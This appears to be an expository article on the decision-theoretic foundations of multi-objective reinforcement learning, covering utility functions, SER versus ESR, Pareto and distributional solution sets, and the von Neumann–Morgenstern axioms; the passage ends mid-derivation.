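# Axiomatic foundations of multi-objective reinforcement learning: deriving utility functions and optimal policies from preferences

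## Policies, return vectors and preferences

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act, guided by a numerical reward after each action. The reward is usually a single number, and the agent tries to collect as much of it as possible on average. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single number with several, one for each objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dam whose operator wants hydroelectric power, enough water for irrigation and a low risk of floods. Improving one of these often worsens another, so there is no best way to run the dam until somebody decides how to trade them off.

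Most research in the field assumes a given way of making comparisons, such as a formula that the user supplies. An axiomatic derivation instead starts from conditions on a person's preferences, called axioms, and identifies the formulas compatible with them. This approach comes from decision theory, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used it in 1944 to derive the rule of maximising expected utility.

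### The decision process

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In a multi-objective Markov decision process, the reward function returns a vector with one number per objective. For the dam, the state might be the water level and the season, the action might be the amount of water to release, and the reward vector might contain the energy produced, the irrigation shortfall and the flood damage, with the last two counted as negatives.

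A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each situation, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy may depend on anything that has happened so far.

With one objective, these distinctions hardly matter, because a finite process with discounted rewards always has an optimal policy that is both deterministic and stationary. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) shows why they matter with several objectives, using an example adapted from White (1982). The process has one state and three actions, with rewards (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1), and the agent keeps choosing forever. If γ = 0.9, always taking the third action gives a discounted return of (10,10). Alternating between the first two,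 starting with the first, gives about (15.8, 14.2), which is higher on both objectives. A deterministic stationary policy cannot alternate, because it always takes the same action in the same state. A stochastic stationary policy that picks either of the first two actions with equal probability at every step has an expected return of (15,15).

The best choice in a state can also depend on the rewards the agent has already collected. Suppose that only the smaller of two totals counts, as in another example from Roijers and colleagues. The agent reaches a state where it can take (4,4) or (0,5), and it has already collected either (3,3) or (5,0). After (3,3), taking (4,4) makes the totals (7,7), while (0,5) makes them (3,8), so (4,4) is better. After (5,0), the same options lead to (9,4) and (5,5), so (0,5) is better.

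Sometimes only deterministic policies are candidates, because the user will not accept random choices. Hayes and colleagues note, for example, that patients would probably object to a treatment plan that picks their medicines at random.

### From policies to lotteries

Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the reward vectors that the agent receives in one run. Their discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

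is the return vector. It has one number per objective, and it is random, because the transitions may be random and so may the policy. Its expectation, V = E[G], is the value vector. V is a fixed list of numbers that describes how the policy does on average.

*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) uses the whole probability distribution of the return vector instead of its average. Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery. In a given environment, each policy therefore yields a lottery over return vectors, and choosing a policy means choosing one of these lotteries.

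In a problem with a single decision, for instance, the agent picks one of three actions and the process ends. Action a gives the return vector (1,0), action b gives (0,1) and action c gives (0.4,0.4). These numbers fit an example from Roijers and colleagues, in which the owner of mining equipment can send it to a site with only the first mineral, a site with only the second, or a site that has both but less in total. A policy consists of three probabilities, p for a, q for b and r for c. Its lottery gives (1,0) with probability p, (0,1) with probability q and (0.4,0.4) with probability r, and its value vector is (p + 0.4r, q + 0.4r).

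An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b has the value vector (0.5,0.5), although each run yields one unit of one mineral and none of the other. A fourth site that yielded (0.5,0.5) for certain would have the same value vector but a very different lottery. Anyone who compares policies by V alone therefore assumes that this difference doesn't matter.

The return vector also leaves out information. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) studies single rewards and defines preferences on lotteries over histories, where a history is the full sequence of observations and actions. Treating return vectors as the outcomes instead merges different histories that have the same discounted totals. For example, a dam operator might mind two dry years in a row more than two dry years a decade apart, for reasons that discounting does not capture. Representing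 that preference would require another objective. Using return vectors as outcomes therefore makes an assumption about what the user cares about, although a mild one if the designer has chosen the objectives well.

Bowling and colleagues also define goals independently of the environment. The environment limits which lotteries the agent can get, but the preferences cover the unattainable ones too. For example, someone facing the three mining sites is supposed to have a view on getting (0.5,0.5) for certain, even though no policy can deliver it. This is a lot to expect of a person, but it means the same preferences still apply when the environment changes, and the theorems that derive formulas from preferences need a rich set of lotteries.

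### Preferences and representation theorems

A preference relation ⪰ compares lotteries, where L ⪰ M means that a person considers lottery L at least as good as lottery M. If L ⪰ M holds and M ⪰ L does not, the person strictly prefers L. If both hold, the person is indifferent. If neither holds, the person cannot compare the two, which is different from being indifferent. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, defines preference relations over random return vectors in this way, with fixed vectors as a special case, and deliberately imposes no further conditions at the start. Incomparability arises easily with several objectives. For example, someone willing to say only that more of every objective is better cannot compare (1,0) with (0,1).

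A utility function u turns a return vector into one number. It represents a preference relation over lotteries when

L ⪰ M exactly when E[u(G)] under L is at least E[u(G)] under M.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two approaches. One can start from utilities and use the formula to determine what to prefer, or start from preferences and derive utilities from them. Representation theorems take the second approach. Such a theorem proves that preferences satisfy certain axioms exactly when a function of a certain form represents those preferences.

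The simplest representation theorem covers a finite set of options and ignores chance. As set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), it states that numbers can reproduce a person's ranking if and only if the person's preferences are complete (any two options are comparable) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). When both conditions hold, we can assign each option a number by counting the options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If someone prefers a to c and c to b, then a gets 3, c gets 2 and b gets 1.

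Any numbers in the same order, such as 100, 2 and 1, would represent the ranking equally well, so their averages are not meaningful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this by comparing an even chance of two options numbered 2 and 4 with an even chance of two options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Relabelling the 5 as 10 preserves the order of the four options but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so it now looks better. A policy yields a lottery, so a utility function for policies must have meaningful averages, which requires the preferences to satisfy further axioms about lotteries themselves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rests on axioms of this kind.

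Under a representation theorem, preferences satisfy a set of axioms if and only if some formula of a stated form fits them. This makes the theorem useful in an argument. Anyone who accepts the axioms must accept that such a formula fits their preferences, so someone who finds every such formula unacceptable must reject at least one axiom and can be asked which.

The theorem is much weaker as a piece of psychology. It establishes that a person with such preferences acts as if maximising the expectation of u, but not that u exists in the person's head or that the person calculates anything. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, stresses that the axioms show only that somebody can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, and that other representations may fit the same preferences. For example, ranking lotteries by the cube of E[u(G)] gives the same order as ranking them by E[u(G)]. Meacham and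 Weisberg (2010), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, go further and argue that such theorems cannot on their own serve as the foundation of decision theory.

Thoma distinguishes realists, who think utility measures something real, such as the strength of a desire, from constructivists, who think it is a convenient summary of preferences. For a constructivist, the advice to maximise expected utility amounts to advice to have preferences that satisfy the axioms. Anyone with such preferences already maximises expected utility by acting on them, and anyone whose preferences violate the axioms has no utility function to maximise. The constructivist view is probably enough for somebody who wants to build an agent, since the task is to rank policies as the user would, and a formula can do that whether or not it measures anything in the user's mind.

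### One decision, several rules

Reasonable rules can conflict even with only three mining sites. The table scores each action, and the coin toss between a and b, in three ways. The weighted sum uses example weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

| Policy | Value vector V | Weighted sum of V | Average of the smaller return | Smaller of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| b | (0, 1) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
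| c | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| a or b, by coin toss | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

An owner who sells both minerals at market prices would naturally use a weighted sum, with the prices as weights. For positive weights w₁ and w₂, action a scores w₁, b scores w₂ and c scores 0.4(w₁ + w₂). The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so c always scores less than the better of a and b. If the weights are equal, a and b tie, along with every random mix of the two. Roijers and colleagues imagine an owner who prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, but no positive prices produce that preference with the numbers used here.

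Now suppose the owner makes an alloy that needs equal amounts of the two minerals. The scarcer mineral limits the output, so the utility function u is the smaller of the two amounts. If the alloy from each run must be made with only that run's minerals, the owner should apply u to each run and then average the results. This criterion is called expected scalarised returns (ESR). Under it, actions a and b score zero, and so does any mix of them. A policy that takes c with probability r scores 0.4r, so the best policy always takes c.

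If the owner can stockpile minerals over many runs, it makes more sense to average the returns first and then apply u. This criterion is called scalarised expected returns (SER). Under SER, the coin toss scores 0.5 and beats c. No policy scores higher, because the two entries of V never add up to more than 1, so the smaller one cannot exceed 0.5. If the owner only accepts deterministic policies, c is optimal under SER instead.

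Finally, the first mineral might have strict priority, with the second used only to break ties. Action a is then best, since no other policy averages 1 on the first objective. It would still be best if b gave (0,1000).

An owner who uses the weighted sum chooses a or b, depending on the prices. One who uses the minimum chooses c or the coin toss, depending on whether they average before or after taking the minimum, and one who uses strict priority chooses a. All of them know what each action yields and how likely each outcome is, but they rank the lotteries differently. More data about the mines would not settle their disagreement, so the choice of rule needs some other justification.

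## Solution concepts that are assumed

The mine owners disagreed because each began with a different solution concept, a rule for deciding which policy or set of policies counts as a solution. The most common one in the field is the Pareto front. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy has at least as high a value on every objective and a higher value on at least one.

### What "axiomatic" means in this literature

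Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning use the word "axiomatic" differently from decision theorists. Roijers and colleagues call an approach axiomatic if it assumes from the start that the Pareto front is the solution. They prefer the utility-based approach, which assumes that somebody eventually picks one policy by applying a utility function that turns each value vector into a single number, even if only in the user's head. A researcher can then derive the solution set from what they know about the utility function, which kinds of policy the user allows, and whether the user needs one policy or several.

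An "axiomatic" researcher, in Roijers and colleagues' sense, therefore assumes the solution. A utility-based researcher assumes a utility function and derives the solution from it. A decision theorist assumes conditions on preferences and derives both the utility function and the solution.

The field still uses Roijers and colleagues' vocabulary. *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) distinguishes axiomatic from utility-based methods and describes the utility-based approach as more prevalent. Röpke's doctoral dissertation, *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (2026), also takes the utility-based approach.

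### Where to apply the utility function

Let Π be the set of policies that the user allows. Each policy π in Π has a random return vector G^π and a value vector V^π = E[G^π]. Given a utility function u, the two criteria from the mining example are

SER: u(E[G^π]) = u(V^π)

ESR: E[u(G^π)].

Scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR) each give every policy a single number, so each ranks all policies. In practice, the choice between them depends on how the user will judge the results, although the expected-utility axioms favour ESR. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) recommends SER for a commuter with a monthly travel budget and ESR for one who cannot be late on any day.

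The criteria agree when u is a weighted sum, because E[w·G] = w·E[G]. A function is concave if its value at the average of any two vectors is at least the average of its values at those vectors. For concave u, Jensen's inequality gives u(E[G]) ≥ E[u(G)], so a policy's SER score is never lower than its ESR score. The difference is a penalty for variability under ESR. The smaller of two amounts is a concave function, which is why the coin toss between sites a and b scored higher under SER.

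Röpke cites a 2024 result by Subramani and colleagues that a suitable utility function under SER can reproduce any ranking of policies that ESR produces. This holds in general only if the designer may also change the objectives. If the two minerals are the only objectives, the coin toss and a site that yields (0.5,0.5) for certain tie under SER for every u, but the alloy maker prefers the certain site under ESR.

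### From a class of utility functions to a set of policies

If the researcher knows u, a single policy is enough. Often they don't. The price of a mineral may change before training ends, or the user may be unable to put a number on the loss of a beautiful view. The researcher can then specify a class 𝒰 of functions to which u might belong. Under SER, the undominated set for that class is

U(Π) = {π in Π : for some u in 𝒰, u(V^π) ≥ u(V^π′) for every π′ in Π}.

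The set U(Π) contains every policy that is optimal for at least one utility function in the class 𝒰. This can be more than the user needs, because several policies may be optimal for the same utility function. A coverage set is a subset of U(Π) that still contains an optimal policy for every u in 𝒰.

The undominated set depends heavily on the choice of 𝒰. If 𝒰 contains a constant function, for example, every policy is optimal for that function, so the undominated set is the whole of Π. Röpke excludes constant functions for this reason, and also excludes functions that assign higher utility to worse outcomes.

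### The Pareto front

One value vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A utility function is strictly increasing if it always gives the dominating vector a higher score. Under SER, the Pareto front is the undominated set for the class of all strictly increasing utility functions.

Any policy π that is optimal for some strictly increasing utility function u is on the Pareto front. If another policy dominated π, that policy would have higher utility under u, so π would not be optimal.

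For the converse, take any policy π* on the Pareto front, with value vector V*. We need a strictly increasing u for which π* is optimal. Start with a strictly increasing function s whose values all lie between 0 and 1, such as the average of 1/(1 + e^(−vᵢ)) over the objectives. Then define

u(v) = s(v) + 1 if v is at least as high as V* on every objective,

u(v) = s(v) otherwise.

This function jumps upwards at V*. It is strictly increasing because s is, and because raising some entries of v without lowering any never removes the extra 1. Since no policy dominates π*, V* is the only attainable value vector that receives the extra 1. So π* scores more than 1, and every policy with a different value vector scores less than 1.

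Roijers and colleagues instead take the converse from a result by Perny and Weng about the Tchebycheff function, which has no jump. It measures how far a value vector falls short of an ideal point p:

u(V) = −maxᵢ wᵢ|pᵢ − Vᵢ| − ε Σᵢ wᵢ|pᵢ − Vᵢ|.

The largest weighted shortfall mostly determines the score, and the small positive number ε makes the function strictly increasing below p. With p = (1,1), weights of 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the mixed mining site c scores −0.306, while a and b score −0.505. An owner with this utility function would choose c from the three sites, but no owner whose utility function is a weighted sum would.

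The theorem justifies the Pareto front for users who judge policies by their average returns and always want more of every objective. Roijers and colleagues find it hard to think of a natural exception to the second condition. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) propose one, motivated by safety, in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that pursues ever more reward can cause harmful side effects if the reward is imperfect, so they suggest the utility function −|ω − G|, where G is the return and ω is a satisfactory amount. If ω is 5, a return of 5 is better than a return of 10. The Pareto front here contains only policies with the highest expected return, so it would omit the policy that this user wants.

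### Weighted sums and mixed policies

A weighted sum scores a policy as w·V^π. If the researcher knows that u is a weighted sum but doesn't know the weights, the undominated set is the convex hull (the term has a slightly different meaning in geometry), which contains every policy that is optimal for some positive weights. The weights must be positive because a weight of zero would let a policy tie for best while doing worse than necessary on the ignored objective. A coverage set for weighted sums is called a convex coverage set.

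For the three mining sites, the Pareto front and the convex hull depend on whether the owner accepts random choices. If the owner doesn't, the Pareto front contains a, b and c, but the convex hull contains only a and b. If the owner does, the coin toss between a and b has value vector (0.5,0.5) and dominates c, so the Pareto front loses c and consists of every mix of a and b. All of these mixes are also in the convex hull, because they tie when the weights are equal. A convex coverage set still needs only a and b.

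More generally, under SER, for any policy, some mix of the members of a convex coverage set matches or dominates it. The agent carries out a mix by drawing one deterministic policy at the start of a run and following it throughout. If no mix matched or dominated some policy, then with two objectives a straight line would separate that policy's value vector from everything the mixes match or dominate. The slope of that line would give weights for which the policy beat every member of the convex coverage set, which is impossible by definition. With more objectives, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

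Roijers and colleagues conclude that, under SER, researchers need to compute a Pareto coverage set directly only if the user wants several policies to choose from, u may be non-linear, and random choices are unacceptable. If u is a weighted sum or the user accepts random choices, a convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies is enough. This conclusion, which they had not seen stated before, weakens the case for the common practice of treating the Pareto front as the default goal.

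More knowledge about u can shrink the set further. If the user always prefers a more equal division of the same total between objectives, Perny and colleagues' Lorenz criterion applies. It sorts the entries of each value vector from lowest to highest, replaces them with running totals, and checks for Pareto dominance. The coin toss becomes (0.5,1), action a becomes (0,1), and c becomes (0.4,0.8). Among all random policies for the three sites, only the equal mix of a and b is undominated. But Roijers and colleagues point out that always preferring a more equal division is a strong assumption, which applies much less widely than the preference for more of each objective.

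### Solution sets for expected scalarised returns

The arguments for replacing c with a coin toss fail under ESR unless u is a weighted sum. The score of a mix is the average of its members' scores, so it can never be higher than the score of its best member. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* gives a medical example in which the objectives are effectiveness and comfort, and the patient's utility is the product of the two. Treatment A yields (1,0) or (0,1) with equal probability, and treatment B yields (0.45,0.45) for certain. A has the better value vector, (0.5,0.5), but its expected utility is 0, compared with 0.2025 for B. B is not on the Pareto front, so a doctor who offered only the treatments on the front would leave out the one that the patient prefers.

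Hayes and colleagues' 2021 guide still listed a coverage set for ESR as an open problem. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) proposed a solution set based on comparing policies' whole return distributions. F_π(v) is the probability that the return vector of policy π is no higher than v on any objective. One policy first-order stochastically dominates another if its F is no larger than the other's at any v, and the dominance is strict if its F is also smaller at some v. The ESR set consists of the policies that no other policy strictly dominates.

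With a single objective, first-order stochastic dominance guarantees at least as high an expected utility for every increasing u. Röpke corrects the 2023 work by noting that, with several objectives, comparing F in this way is only a weak form of dominance and gives no such guarantee. The standard definition is stricter and requires the dominating policy to be at least as likely to produce an outcome in every set that contains, for each of its vectors, all the vectors that are at least as good.

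Röpke's counterexample has two lotteries. X gives (2,4) with probability 2/3 and (4,2) with probability 1/3, while Y gives (2,2), (2,4) or (4,4) with equal probability. X dominates Y in the weak sense. But the alloy maker, whose utility is the smaller of the two amounts, always gets a utility of 2 from X and gets 8/3 on average from Y.

The 2023 work uses a slightly stronger condition, distributional dominance, which requires first-order stochastic dominance and strict dominance on at least one objective taken by itself. The policies that no other policy distributionally dominates form the distributional undominated set (DUS). The DUS contains the Pareto front because distributional dominance implies Pareto dominance between the value vectors.

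The added condition doesn't solve the alloy maker's problem. If X gives (2.1,4) instead of (2,4), it distributionally dominates Y, so the DUS excludes Y. But the alloy maker averages only about 2.07 from X, compared with 2.67 from Y.

For two objectives, the theorems cover people who are "multivariate risk-averse", which means that u is strictly increasing and ∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂ ≤ 0. For them, an extra unit of one objective is worth no more when the other is plentiful than when it is scarce. Such a person likes an even chance of (1,0) or (0,1) at least as much as an even chance of (0,0) or (1,1). The alloy maker has the opposite preference, since the first gamble never yields any alloy. The theorems also do not cover the patient in the paper's motivating example, whose utility function, the product of effectiveness and comfort, has a positive cross-derivative. The DUS nevertheless happens to include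 treatment B.

The DUS may also contain policies that no expected-utility maximiser would choose. The convex distributional undominated set (CDUS) removes policies that a mixture of other policies' return distributions distributionally dominates. Removing them is safe for multivariate risk-averse users with two objectives, because the mixture gives any such user a higher expected utility than the removed policy. The mixture's expected utility is an average over its members, so at least one member must also have a higher expected utility than the removed policy. The CDUS therefore includes every policy that is optimal for some user in this class, but this argument does not show that every policy in the CDUS is optimal for such a user.

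The convex hull lies inside both the Pareto front and the CDUS, both of which lie inside the DUS. Neither the Pareto front nor the CDUS contains the other in general. The CDUS can include policies outside the Pareto front. For example, one policy always yields (1,5), and another yields (1,10) with probability 0.49 and (1,0) otherwise. The second policy is Pareto-dominated because its value vector is (1,4.9), but only it can satisfy someone who needs ten units of the second objective.

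The table applies each set to the mining sites. Under ESR, once random choices are acceptable, nothing can be ruled out.

| Solution set | Type of user | No random choices | Random choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto front | SER, any strictly increasing u | a, b, c | every mix of a and b |
| Convex hull | any positive weighted sum | a, b | every mix of a and b |
| Smallest convex coverage set | any positive weighted sum | a, b | a, b |
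| Lorenz-optimal set | SER, prefers equal division | a, b, c | equal mix of a and b |
| DUS and CDUS | ESR, multivariate risk-averse | a, b, c | every policy |

The distributional sets were also large in the 2023 experiments. In small random decision processes, with 15 states, four actions and at most seven steps, the algorithm found a DUS of 639 policies on average. About 53% of them belonged to the CDUS, 3.4% to the Pareto front and 1.3% to the convex hull. Learning the DUS took 17 hours on average.

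### The case for the utility-based approach

Hayes and colleagues argue that the Pareto front is often too large to compute and that researchers who aim for it cannot easily use what they know about the user. For example, if the user will sell the objectives as goods on an open market, the utility function is typically a weighted sum, and most of the front may be irrelevant. They recommend first collecting information about the user's utility function and deciding which policies are acceptable, then deriving the solution concept, and finally choosing an algorithm. The theorems above support this advice because they show when a smaller set can replace the Pareto front without loss and, under ESR, when the front leaves out the best policy.

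The utility-based approach is harder to follow when there is no particular user. Teoh and colleagues evaluate algorithms mainly with a measure based on the Pareto front, because specifying a meaningful utility function for a benchmark task is often infeasible. They also object that the utility-based approach requires a utility function that one can write down and know in advance. Röpke denies that it requires either. The objection applies to algorithms that train a policy for each setting of the weights in a known formula, but finding a coverage set for a broad class of utility functions requires knowing only the class. Röpke recommends first learning a large set, such as the DUS, and then pruning it after learning more about the user.

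Röpke assumes that people choose from a set of options according to an underlying utility function, and calls this the minimal assumption. Vamplew and colleagues also state that the utility-based paradigm assumes such a function exists. The approach further assumes that some policy attains the maximum utility, which is not always true. Neither work derives these assumptions from more basic ones.

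Vamplew and colleagues also broaden the definition of a utility function to include functions of the whole return distribution, such as the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. Neither SER nor ESR can express such functions in general. The broader definition makes it easier to accept that a utility function exists, but assuming one exists then rules out much less.

The premise is especially doubtful for some of the users whom Roijers and colleagues want to help, such as committees and legislatures whose members have different preferences. Suppose three co-owners vote on the mining sites. The first prefers a to b and b to c, the second prefers b to c and c to a, and the third prefers c to a and a to b. The group then prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each by two votes to one. A utility function for the group would need u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), which is impossible. The co-owners can still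 pick a site, but not by maximising a function that represents their votes.

They can still use the Pareto front. If all three judge policies by average returns and want more of both minerals, then whenever one policy dominates another, they will all prefer the dominating one. This justifies the Pareto front using only their preferences, without requiring the group to have a utility function.

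## From the expected-utility axioms to a utility function

The three co-owners have no joint utility function because their votes form a cycle. A single person's preferences may not have a utility function either, so it is a substantive assumption that every user has one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem replaces this assumption with four conditions on how a person compares lotteries. The theorem also implies that the utility function applies to the return vector of each run before averaging, so someone who accepts the four conditions should use ESR. SER with a non-linear utility function usually violates one of these conditions.

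### The four axioms

If L and N are lotteries over return vectors and p is a probability, then pL + (1 − p)N is the lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, state the axioms in essentially this form:

- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ⪰ M or M ⪰ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ⪰ M and M ⪰ N, then L ⪰ N.
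- Independence: for any L, M and N and any p strictly between 0 and 1, L ⪰ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ⪰ pM + (1 − p)N.
- Continuity: if L ⪰ M and M ⪰ N, then for some p the person is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.

Their version of independence also allows the shared lottery N to have probability 1. We must exclude that case, because both mixes would then equal N, and the axiom would imply that all lotteries are equally good.

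Completeness means that, given any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A mine owner who does not yet know what the minerals are for may find it hard to compare (3,1) with (1,4), and the axiom also requires comparisons between all gambles over these outcomes. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, describes completeness as an idealisation of how people behave.

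Transitivity rules out circular preferences like those in the co-owners' votes. The usual argument for it is that someone with such preferences would lose money. If they prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and start with b, they will pay a little to swap b for a, then a for c, then c for b. They end up with b again and have paid three times.

For independence, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh imagine a person choosing between L and M after a coin has landed but before anyone has looked at it. If it shows heads, the person gets N either way. If it shows tails, they get the option they chose. The choice matters only after tails, so a person who prefers L to M should choose L. Similarly, a mine owner who would prefer site c to site a without a strike should still prefer c when a strike might close all the mines and leave the owner with (0,0). *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares independence to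 cancellation in algebra, because the shared part drops out of the comparison. Independence is often the most controversial of the four axioms. As Li notes, people's choices can violate it, most famously in a set of gambles known as the Allais paradox.

Continuity means that even a very good or very bad outcome can be traded off against others if its probability is small enough. If an owner ranks (1,1) above (0.4,0.4) and (0.4,0.4) above (0,0), then some lottery between (1,1) and (0,0) is as good to the owner as getting (0.4,0.4) for certain. An owner who gives the first mineral strict priority violates this axiom.

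Despite its name, the continuity axiom does not make u a continuous function of the amounts. For example, if a user needs ten units of the second objective and cares about nothing else, their utility function jumps from 0 to 1 at ten units, yet their preferences satisfy all four axioms.

### The theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms exactly when there is a function u from return vectors to numbers such that the person ranks lotteries by E[u(G)].

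The function is unique up to its zero point and unit. If u represents the preferences, then so does αu + β for any β and any positive α, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit also differ only in zero point and unit, so if one rise in temperature is twice as large as another in Celsius, it is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. Averages of u are therefore meaningful, unlike averages of numbers that only give a ranking.

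The theorem covers lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. This is enough for any finite decision process that ends after a fixed number of steps and has finitely many possible rewards. A process that never ends can have infinitely many possible returns, and the theorem then needs further technical conditions.

Li proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proof is correct, but its continuity axiom is too strong. It requires that whenever L ⪰ M, M ⪰ N and L is strictly better than N, some mix of L and N is strictly better than M. If M is L itself, some mix of L and N must be strictly better than L. But independence implies that replacing part of L with something worse makes it worse, so only a person who is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy both axioms. The usual version avoids this problem by applying only when M is strictly worse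 than L and strictly better than N.

Because the theorem works in both directions, the axioms provide a test of whether a utility function can express an objective. If the objective violates even one axiom, no utility function can express it. Conversely, *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that if no function from trajectories to numbers can express an objective, the objective must violate one of the axioms. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) similarly notes that an objective cannot be equivalent to both an expected utility and a non-expected utility.

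### Building the utility function from gambles

The standard proof constructs u by finding, for each outcome, a gamble that a person considers exactly as good. Suppose an owner ranks four outcomes, from best to worst, as (1,1), (0.4,0.4), (1,0), (0,1). The proof sets u(1,1) = 1 and u(0,1) = 0. The utility of each outcome in between is the probability p at which the owner finds it exactly as good as a gamble that gives (1,1) with probability p and (0,1) otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists. If p is 0.5 for (0.4,0.4) and 0.2 for (1,0), then u(0.4,0.4) = 0.5 and u(1,0) = 0.2.

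| Outcome | Equally good chance of (1,1) | u | 20u + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| (0.4,0.4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| (1,0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 14 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The owner can now compare (0.4,0.4) for certain with a lottery M that gives (1,1) with probability 0.3, (1,0) with probability 0.5 and (0,1) with probability 0.2. The owner finds (1,0) as good as a 0.2 chance of (1,1) and otherwise (0,1), so by independence we can replace (1,0) inside M with that gamble. This makes the total chance of (1,1) 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, and otherwise the owner gets (0,1). So M is as good as a 0.4 chance of (1,1), while (0.4,0.4) is as good as a 0.5 chance.

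Independence also implies that a larger chance of the best outcome is better. The two gambles differ only with probability 0.1, when one gives (1,1) and the other gives (0,1). By transitivity, the owner prefers (0.4,0.4) to M. The expected utilities, 0.5 and 0.4, are the chances of getting the best outcome. The scores in the last column of the table, 20 and 18, put the two options in the same order.

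This owner's utility function is not a weighted sum. The only weighted sum plus a constant that fits the other three answers is x + 0.8y − 0.8, which gives (0.4, 0.4) a utility of −0.08 instead of 0.5. The owner likes balance, and the axioms allow that preference.

### From histories to return vectors

So far, the outcomes have been return vectors. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh instead apply the theorem to trajectories, which record every state and action in a run. Each trajectory then has a utility, but the four axioms alone do not restrict how the utilities of different trajectories are related. An agent might therefore need to consider its whole history, not just its current state, to decide what to do next.

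To get from there to a function of G, we must also assume that any two histories with the same return vector are equally good. Two such histories then have the same utility, so we can write the utility as u(G). Work on multi-objective reinforcement learning usually leaves this premise unstated. The dam operator who especially minds consecutive dry years may satisfy all four axioms and still reject it. The only remedy is to add an objective, because G does not record whether dry years were consecutive and no choice of u can recover that information.

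Given the premise, the axioms yield ESR. They do not restrict the shape of u, which may be a weighted sum, the smaller of two amounts, a product or a threshold. Nor does u have to be increasing. For example, Vamplew and colleagues' function −|ω − G|, which penalises returns above a satisfactory level, also satisfies the axioms.

Hayes and colleagues describe SER as the most common criterion in multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning, and ESR as extensively understudied. Part of the reason is that standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a policy's value into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. This split fails under ESR when u is non-linear, because the utility of a total is then not the sum of the utilities of its parts.

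### How SER breaks independence

SER scores each lottery by the number u(V), so its ranking is complete and transitive. The ranking also satisfies continuity if u is continuous, but it violates independence.

An owner who uses SER with u equal to the smaller amount is indifferent between sites a and b, because both score 0. Independence requires the owner to stay indifferent when each site is mixed with b in equal proportions. Mixing b with itself gives b, which scores 0, but mixing a with b gives the coin toss, which scores 0.5. The owner therefore strictly prefers the coin toss, which violates independence.

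No expected utility can reproduce this ranking, however complicated the function, because under ESR a mix never scores higher than its best member.

Mixing can also lower the score. With u(x,y) = x² + y², an example from *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, a and b each score 1 under SER, but the coin toss scores 0.5. The paper also compares two lotteries with this function. The first gives (4,3) or (2,3) with equal probability, and the second gives (1,3) with probability 0.9 and (10,2) with probability 0.1. The first lottery scores higher under SER, by 18 to 12.02, but the second scores higher under ESR, by 19.4 to 19, because ESR squares the rare 10 before averaging.

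The unseen coin helps show why the violation is troubling for someone who will mine only once. After the toss, the owner will have either (1,0) or (0,1), and each scores 0. If the owner then applied SER again, they would pay for another toss, and then another, even though no number of tosses will produce any alloy.

Other objectives break independence too, including the constraints on expected returns that Bowling and colleagues discuss.

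### Why only weighted sums remain

The conflict extends beyond these two functions. Suppose a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms and the person judges policies by V alone, so that any two lotteries with the same value vector are equally good to them. By the theorem, there is a function u whose expected value represents their preferences.

Take any two return vectors x and y and any probability p. The lottery that gives x with probability p and y otherwise has expected utility pu(x) + (1 − p)u(y). Its value vector is px + (1 − p)y. Receiving the vector px + (1 − p)y for certain has the same value vector, so the person must be indifferent between the two. Therefore

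u(px + (1 − p)y) = pu(x) + (1 − p)u(y).

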